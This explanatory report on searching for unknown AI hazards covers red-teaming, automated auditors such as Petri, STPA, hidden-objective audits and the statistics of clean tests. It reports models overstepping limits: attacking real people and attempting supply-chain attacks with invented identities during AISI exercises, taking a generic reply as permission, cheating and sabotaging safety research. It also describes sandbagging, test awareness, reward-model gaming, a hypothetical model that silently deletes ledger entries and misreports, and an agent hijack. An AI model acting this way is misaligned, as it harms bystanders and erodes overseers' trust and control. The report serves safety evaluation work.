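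To score well on open-ended red-teaming, a developer must commit to a process for finding unknown risks before release. It must also state what time, resources, access and expertise the searchers will have, and why these are adequate. An internal process counts for 70% of the score and one run by outsiders for 30%. The table gives scores from a later revision of the rating, which changed some overall scores slightly but none of the open-ended red-teaming scores.

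| Developer | Overall score | Coverage of known risks | Open-ended red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 38% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 63% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 43% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 18% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 13% | 0% |
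| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Even Amazon's 10% means that its framework barely acknowledges the subject. G42 and NVIDIA received 10% for an internal process and nothing for an external one. The rating also covered whether developers would update their models of how harm occurs after a red team found something new, and only NVIDIA scored above zero, again with 10%. Meta scored 63% on the related task of monitoring released models for novel risks, much higher than the others.

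Open-ended red-teaming makes up only 5% of the overall score. An excellent commitment to it would have raised Anthropic's score from 34% to 39%, so readers can hardly tell from the totals whether a developer has made one.

No developer appears to have replied publicly to these scores. One fair objection is that the rating measures written commitments and ignores what developers do in practice. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and the reports that accompany new models, partly because large companies publish more of them, and they acknowledge that some companies would otherwise have scored higher. In 2022, for instance, a research team asked people to use their own creativity to get an AI assistant to behave badly in open-ended conversations. That work did search for hazards, but Stelling and colleagues doubted whether a developer should still receive credit for such work if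 its current framework does not mention it.

Their doubt is reasonable, because a developer can quietly drop a practice it never promised to continue. The zeros mean that nine developers had made no such promise in their frameworks as of October 2025, but are weak evidence of how much those developers searched.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed safety frameworks more generally and graded nine companies between B- and F. Its grades are only partly independent of the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, because an earlier edition of the index used them.

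### Requirements in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that, as Stelling and colleagues note, must cover internal deployment. The Act mainly concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

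California's severity threshold is thus much lower than OpenAI's, at about 50 casualties instead of thousands, but its definition covers only these kinds of incident. Emotional dependence would not count however many people it harmed, because the injuries would come from millions of separate conversations. A developer can include more hazards in its framework, but under this definition it does not have to look for them.

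New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of the same four types or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human involvement. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

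Federal testing is voluntary. In June 2025, the Commerce Department directed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in cooperation with developers, to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable", like OpenAI's "measurable", may favour hazards that already have a convincing test. The EU Code is broader than these American rules because companies that follow it must draw up their own list of risks as well as cover the specified ones.

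### Dividing 200 hours

Developers have limited time, so choosing hazards also means deciding how much of it to spend testing those on the list and how much to spend looking for others. In an example with invented numbers, Marten's evaluators have 200 hours before release. They can test the safeguards against a known hazard, such as the model helping with biological weapons, or they can search for hazards that are not on the list.

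Suppose a possible flaw in the safeguards against biological misuse has an expected harm of 100 units (the probability that the flaw exists and leads to harm, multiplied by the size of the harm). The first 100 hours of testing would prevent 70 units, because evaluators begin with the attacks they think most likely to work. Another 100 hours, spent on variations and less promising attacks, would prevent only 15 more.

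The unlisted hazards have a total expected harm of 120 units. They are harder to find, so 100 hours of search would prevent a quarter of that harm, or 30 units, and 200 hours would prevent 48 units. For simplicity, we assume the developer fully repairs whatever the evaluators find.

| Hours on the known hazard | Hours of search | Harm prevented by testing | Harm prevented by search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
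| 200 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Testing the known hazard prevents 70 units of harm in the first 100 hours but only 15 in the second 100, while the first 100 hours of search prevent 30. An even split is therefore the best of the three plans. More generally, evaluators should move time to search once an hour of search would prevent more harm than another hour of testing.

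The result depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. If unlisted hazards carry 120 units of harm, 100 hours of search must prevent more than 12.5% of it, or 15 units, to beat the extra testing. If they carry only 50 units, search with the same 25% success rate would prevent 12.5 units, and the evaluators should spend all 200 hours on the known hazard. They can estimate the value of extra testing from earlier models, by checking how often the later hours found anything. They have much less evidence about how much harm would come from hazards that nobody has described.

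A developer that wants to search less can exploit this uncertainty by assuming that little is left to find. Counting only the harm prevented in one release also undervalues search. If the evaluators discover that Marten deletes ledger entries, they can write a short test for that behavior and run it on every later model.

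## How open-ended searches for hazards are carried out

The value of an hour of searching depends on the method. Searchers can question the model themselves, use another model to generate thousands of questions for it, or study how the parts of the surrounding system might combine to cause harm. Researchers have also begun to hide flaws and measure how often searchers find them.

### Expert red teaming

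Red-teamers who work without a script start with access to a model, some documentation and their own knowledge of how similar systems fail. They try things and follow up on whatever looks odd.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such search. In July 2025, specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on its own computer. Early access helped them learn how it was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws but at first thought both were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged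 into.

A checklist that rated each flaw separately would probably have recorded two minor defects. The team saw the danger because its members understood both conventional computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents. But the product they attacked was already in use, so the case is better evidence of what skilled people can find than of whether they can find it before release.

Red-teamers can work through an ordinary account, but they can see more if the developer shows them the model's reasoning and gives them a version without safeguards. A finding is any behaviour that they can reproduce and connect to a plausible harm, which leaves a lot to their judgement. The main resource they need is expert time. Twelve people working forty hours each use 480 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year, before anyone checks their reports. Even then they cover few situations, and specialists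 tend to look in the areas they were trained in.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a model that questions another model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free auditing tool that runs mostly without people. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. In one seed, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm learns that, starting the next day, it must steer every client into high-risk investments to raise fees. The auditor then plays the firm's staff, invents the client files, and makes up the results when the model under test uses a tool. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.

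A third model, the judge, picks out the important passages in the transcript and then scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details when it had to quote evidence first. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise their seeds.

For its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five different models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 7,770 conversations. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take a person about 1,300 hours. Petri needs little access, since it can test a model through the same connection that software developers use. Anthropic warns that the judge's scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, because most seeds do not try to bring out any particular behaviour. A person still has to read the transcript and decide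 whether the model did something wrong.

Early auditors asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial scenarios, and either gave up too soon or pressed the model until it misbehaved. Researchers designed one set of scenarios to test whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, but the auditor sometimes asked it whether any authorities ought to know, which tested whether the model would respond to a hint instead. Anthropic also found that current models were not very good at inventing broad strategies, although they could turn one seed into many similar ones. Petri therefore mostly explores variations on ideas that people have already had.

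Another problem is that models can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses rewritten seeds and adds a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models seemed to miss them. A model may therefore misbehave less often in the new version only because it didn't notice those opportunities.

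Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that researchers can now adjust the auditor and the tested model separately, and that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An add-on called Dish tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic also linked Petri to Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian's independence should make Petri more credible to other companies, but the seeds are public, so developers could train their models to handle them well, deliberately or by accident.

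### Hazard analysis borrowed from engineering

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires only a description of the system, whereas red-teamers and automated auditors need a model to interact with. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for complex engineered systems. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

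The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to each part and what information comes back. For each order, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these failures.

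For Marten, the hypothetical model that deleted ledger entries, the loss would be a client's false accounts, and the hazard would be a ledger that changes without the accountant's knowledge. In the analysts' diagram, the accountant gives orders to Marten, which edits the ledger and reports that it balances. One unsafe action is deleting an entry instead of flagging a mismatch. Nobody would notice the deletion because everything the accountant knows about the ledger comes from Marten. The firm could then add a separate log of deletions, without knowing whether Marten would ever delete anything.

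A finding in STPA is an unsafe action together with an explanation of how it could happen. The analysts need to know about permissions, procedures and software connections, which outsiders often cannot see. STPA mainly requires time from people who understand the system, and systems with more parts take longer. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI agent and concluded that it could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. But STPA cannot measure how often a model will take an unsafe action, and analysts may overlook a connection that is missing from their diagram.

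### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows what an ordinary search has missed, but researchers can check a search against a flaw they planted themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when users would not want it. They gave it invented documents describing the graders' supposed biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of separate habits.

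Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its training data and weights all discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used interpretability tools, which translate patterns inside a model into concepts people can recognise.

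The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, and that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. If a flaw arises by accident, the training data may contain no such evidence of it.

Automated investigators have done less well on the same model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues found in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that a single investigation by an AI agent discovered the hidden objective 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Repeating an automated search and combining the results can therefore make up for some of its unreliability.

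*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, found that deeper access to a model does not always help searchers find hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not disclose when asked. Their automated investigator did best with tools that only required conversing with the model, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone did not improve the investigator's results. Deeper access probably helps most when searchers know how to use it. Hidden behaviours were also easier to find in models trained on documents, such as the one Marks and colleagues studied, than in models trained on examples of the behaviour.

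Planted flaws can be even harder to find if the model hides what it can do. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones did.

### How a surprise becomes a test

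A single alarming transcript may be a fluke, so researchers try to reproduce the behaviour, change the circumstances to see what it depends on, define exactly what qualifies as an instance, and measure how often it occurs.

During its first trial of Petri, Anthropic noticed models telling outsiders about apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four factors that might encourage this, and designed experiments that varied them. Models sometimes reported a company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been responding partly to the form of the story, so a test that treated every report as good ethical judgement would have been misleading.

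AISI's widely reported finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also began with unexpected behaviour, in this case by other models. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models were trying to solve an exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, using invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

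AISI was measuring what the models could do and did not expect behaviour this severe. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI might have noticed this combination beforehand through an STPA exercise, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

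AISI was already looking for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on, when it tested Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the July incident and similar ones at AI companies. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, guiding it on what was likely to bring out the behaviour, and ran each scenario five times. In each, the tested model faced a difficult security exercise with a list of permitted targets and a record of failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. An adapted version of Petri simulated everything outside the model, so no attack could reach a real system.

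The evaluation divided the behaviour into five stages: researching an outside party, preparing an attack, creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. The first two have no effect outside the exercise. The result depends heavily on which stage is counted, because every model AISI has tested this way often researched outsiders, but only some went further.

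Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures count attempts, whether or not the simulated project accepted the code. AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of it, so the figures are not estimates of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

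The 29.2% figure for Astra could be too high or too low even for these scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate. But ten of the scenarios were those that had most often provoked Astra in early tests, and it reached the last stage in 26 of their 50 runs. If the 29.2% covers all 500 runs, leaving out those ten scenarios would lower it only to about 27%. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the same ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed was out of scope, and Astra then reached the last stage in 4 of 49 runs.

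The test also produced an unexpected result. In 82% of runs of those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific, which neither of the older OpenAI models ever did. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Evaluators could now build a separate test of what models accept as permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, since Astra may behave better than its predecessor in everyday work but worse when it faces a nearly impossible security exercise. A developer who looked only at the average across ordinary tasks could miss the worse behaviour.

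### Varying the original incident

AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. During the July test, the model had described its targets as simulated, so it might have misunderstood the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

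After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A simple misunderstanding therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour. The experiment also shows that asking a model whether an action is acceptable can be a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

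Järviniemi and colleagues then ran the 100-scenario test on eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
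| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero may mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that the attack was wrong or not allowed, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much came from the models guessing that they were in a test.

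In 89% of runs, Astra instead stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might not have attacked the targets if it had believed they were real. Souly and colleagues still considered its behaviour worrying, because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and because the attacks broke its instructions even in a simulation.

### Objections to open-ended search

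Nobody had agreed in advance whether attacks in 29.2% of these runs would be too many for Astra to be released. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and AISI published its full results on 28 September. Once the finding has been turned into a repeatable test, the developer can set a limit on the result before testing its next model. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction since the summer's incidents by introducing behavioural evaluations that can block a model's internal use. However, a test with a limit has the same weaknesses as any other threshold test.

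Searchers can also miss hazards they don't imagine. The July incident surprised AISI, but the software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had seen warning signs a week earlier, when it reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In April, it had tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way against safety research, and found that an earlier Mythos model did so 7% of the time. AISI cautioned then that its tests covered only a limited range of bad behaviour. It apparently did not ask whether a model that cheats in an exercise might also attack bystanders.

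Developers can partly compensate for this by sharing incidents and recruiting searchers with different backgrounds. Anthropic's advice on writing seeds is to start with a wide range of ideas, including implausible ones, and try them on older models that misbehave more readily. AISI's test of Astra shows how much a shared incident can help, since the same behaviour turned up in models from two companies. But shared incidents mainly help evaluators find failures similar to known ones. AISI concluded that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security.

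Even imaginative searchers may spend their time on easy findings. If an employer counts reports, a red-teamer can look more productive by collecting ten rude answers than by spending the same time understanding one subtle deception. With an automated auditor, people usually read only the transcripts that the judge ranks most worrying. If Marten quietly deleted an entry and produced a tidy ledger, the judge might rate the conversation as excellent work. AISI had a similar problem when its tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about being in a simulation, because the model's reasoning read so differently from that of earlier models. Checking each message separately caught more of these remarks.

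Searchers can guard against this by reading a random sample of the transcripts the judge labelled harmless, and by leaving known problems to automatic tests. OpenAI, for example, reruns attacks that defeated the safety training of its earlier models. These attacks were selected because they worked on the older models, so the tests make newer models look better by comparison. OpenAI reduces another source of bias by taking half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model it did not use in training.

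A search may also change nothing. OpenAI says CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to security improvements. After the July incident, AISI decided to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they run, and check that exercises are solvable. These are all changes to safeguards or procedures, and it is harder to find an open-ended search that stopped a release. Safeguards may often be the right response, as they could have been for Astra. Developers could make findings harder to ignore by specifying in advance who must respond to each one, by what date, and whether the release must wait for the response.

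## What it means when a test or a search finds nothing

Often a test runs thousands of times without a failure, or a team searches for weeks and reports nothing serious. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials, how closely they resemble real use, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure. Statisticians, ecologists and software engineers have found ways to quantify parts of this question.

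### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails at a task with probability p each time it tries. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, evaluators can ask how large p could be before the run became an implausible piece of luck. By convention they call a chance of 5% implausible, so they look for the value of p at which

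(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced.

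After 1,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that will fail thousands of times.

Evaluators can also use the formula before a test to work out its detectable rate, the lowest failure frequency that the planned number of trials would probably reveal. A thousand trials have a 95% chance of showing a failure that occurs 0.3% of the time, but they will probably miss anything much rarer. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of one million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%.

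| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 95% |

As the last row shows, evaluators who want to establish that a failure will occur less than once, on average, in a given number of uses need about three times that many trials without a failure. For a popular model, the test would need more trials than the number of uses it was meant to predict.

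Even at 95% confidence, a test can miss faults by chance. If a model had twenty different faults, each appearing in 0.3% of conversations, 1,000 trials would miss one of them on average. Marten's 200 clean ledger jobs support an upper bound of 1.5%, which is 75 times its true rate of one deletion in 5,000 jobs. Evaluators would have needed about 15,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

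### What the rule assumes

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent. In Anthropic's first trial of its auditing tool Petri, each model had 555 conversations, which started from only 111 situations. If a failure depends mostly on the situation, five conversations that begin the same way give little more evidence than one. Finding no failures in one of those models would then support an upper bound on its failure rate of about 2.7%, not 0.5%. An evaluator who repeats ten prompts a hundred times each has 1,000 trials but perhaps only ten situations. Finding no failures in ten situations is compatible with failures in about a quarter of all situations.

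The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. If evaluation awareness makes a language model behave better in tests, more trials of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not in real use.

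When a developer retrains a model after finding a failure, the earlier clean trials were run on a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that testers can only rule that out by running the repaired system for a long time. Some of the earlier evidence probably still applies when the change is small, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much.

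Finally, a failure is recorded only if the human or automated grader recognises it. If the grader notices a fraction s of failures, a clean record over n trials limits only the rate of noticed failures, s × p, so the bound on the true rate p becomes 3/(s × n). With 1,000 trials, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.375% if the grader catches 80% of failures, and to 3% if it catches 10%. Evaluators can measure s by mixing known failures into the transcripts and counting how many the grader catches.

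When s is zero, as it is for any failure the grader was not told to notice, the test gives no upper bound on the failure rate. A grader looking only for help with weapons could pass 1,000 of Marten's transcripts even if a third of them contained a deletion. The rule of three therefore applies only to failures that somebody has named, and a claim of "no failures in 1,000 trials" is incomplete without a list of what counted as a failure.

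### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and it is difficult to show that a system meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the requirement excessive, since it still implies about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

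In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take to reveal a rare failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That is more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

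Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, so they might hope to predict a program's later reliability by extrapolating from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

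Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, but the total time spent on testing rose by a factor of almost 12. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving faults that cause rarer failures after each repair. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

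Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a clean run. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, they derived a simple formula. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give a 50% chance that the system will last as long again, and a 10% chance that it will last nine times as long again. Counting conversations instead of hours, after 1,000 clean conversations the chance that the next 10 million will all be clean is only about one in 10,000. To be more confident than this, the observer needs strong evidence from outside the test.

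A developer's record can add to the evidence from a clean test. Under similar assumptions, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last nine models all proved safe could claim a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. They thought a good record and a long clean test together would justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

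These arguments have held up well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing. Two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the one-in-a-billion requirements had prompted it.

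How far the arguments apply to language models is less clear. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. In their example, a flight-control computer that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system that received one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers of language models have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies at once, and a test of a million conversations is feasible.

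Popular models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once a day on average. Someone would also have to check the answers, and Butler and Finelli observed that checking often takes much longer than running the program.

Most failures don't require this much precision. If a developer can tolerate one rude answer in 1,000, a test of a few thousand conversations is enough. Testing alone is not enough when a failure would be so harmful that even a handful among billions of uses would be too many.

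### Forecasting rare behaviours

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of questions if they don't treat each answer as a simple pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the hundredth attempt, because its answers vary at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If a model refuses two requests once each, an ordinary test records the same result for both, even though one may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 1 billion.

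The method measures these probabilities for a small set of requests, tracks how the highest ones grow as the set gets larger, and extends the trend. Suppose evaluators measure 1,000 requests and find that the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenth-highest is roughly the maximum to expect among 100 requests, and the highest is roughly the maximum to expect among 1,000. A tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third.

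Jones and colleagues found that this proportional reduction tends to continue. If it does here, the exponent for the worst of 10,000 requests would be about 2.7, giving a probability of one in 460. For the worst of 100,000, it would be about 1.8, or one in 60, so an attacker who sent that many could expect to find one that worked fairly often, even though none of the evaluators' 1,000 requests came close. Their method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of using only two.

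To test it, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating answers repeatedly. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close.

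Some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The average error in that wider set was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests instead of the worst ones.

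The researchers also generated many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword, which is closer to ordinary testing. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when none of the sampled instructions had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a forecast matters most.

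Many requests that are each unlikely to produce a dangerous answer can also add up to a high risk. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-50,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst request.

The method covers rarer failures than the rule of three does, but it makes most of the same assumptions. Someone must still name the behaviour and be able to recognise it, and the test requests must come from the same population as the real ones. Attackers change their requests when old ones fail, and users find new uses for a model, so the two populations will rarely match exactly. Developers can bring them closer by drawing on earlier conversations, as OpenAI does in its forecasts.

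The trend may also not hold at the scale of deployment. The experiments extrapolated to about 1,000 times the size of the sample, whereas a developer with 1,000 test requests and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate to a million times the size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they lacked the resources to check. The line also depends on only ten requests, so a few unusual ones could tilt it.

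### Good–Turing and the chance of something new

An open-ended search has no single failure rate to bound, but evaluators can estimate how likely they are to find a new type of failure if they continue. Suppose they read 2,000 transcripts, sort the failures into types, and find that 12 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript will show a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

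If one transcript were removed from the pile, a failure in it would be new to someone who had read all the others only if that type of failure appeared nowhere else. If each of the 12 types came from a different transcript, this is true of 12 of the 2,000 transcripts. The next transcript is much like one removed at random, so its chance of showing a new type of failure should also be about 12 in 2,000.

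At a rate of 0.6%, about 60,000 of every 10 million conversations would contain a type of failure the evaluators had never seen. That estimate is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the different types are. With 2,000 independent samples, the true value is within about 11 percentage points of the estimate 95% of the time. Errors are usually much smaller in practice, but the guarantee alone does not rule out a rate of nearly 12%.

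Evaluators also can't work out from the 0.6% how many types remain undiscovered. It could represent 60 types that each occur once in 10,000 conversations, or 6,000 types that each occur once in a million. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a rainforest. The statistician Anne Chao argued that a sample can support only a lower limit on the total, because any number of very rare species could go unseen. Her formula estimates the minimum number of unseen types from the number seen once and the number seen twice. If 12 types appeared once and 6 appeared twice, the estimated minimum would be 12²/(2 × 6), or 12 unseen types.

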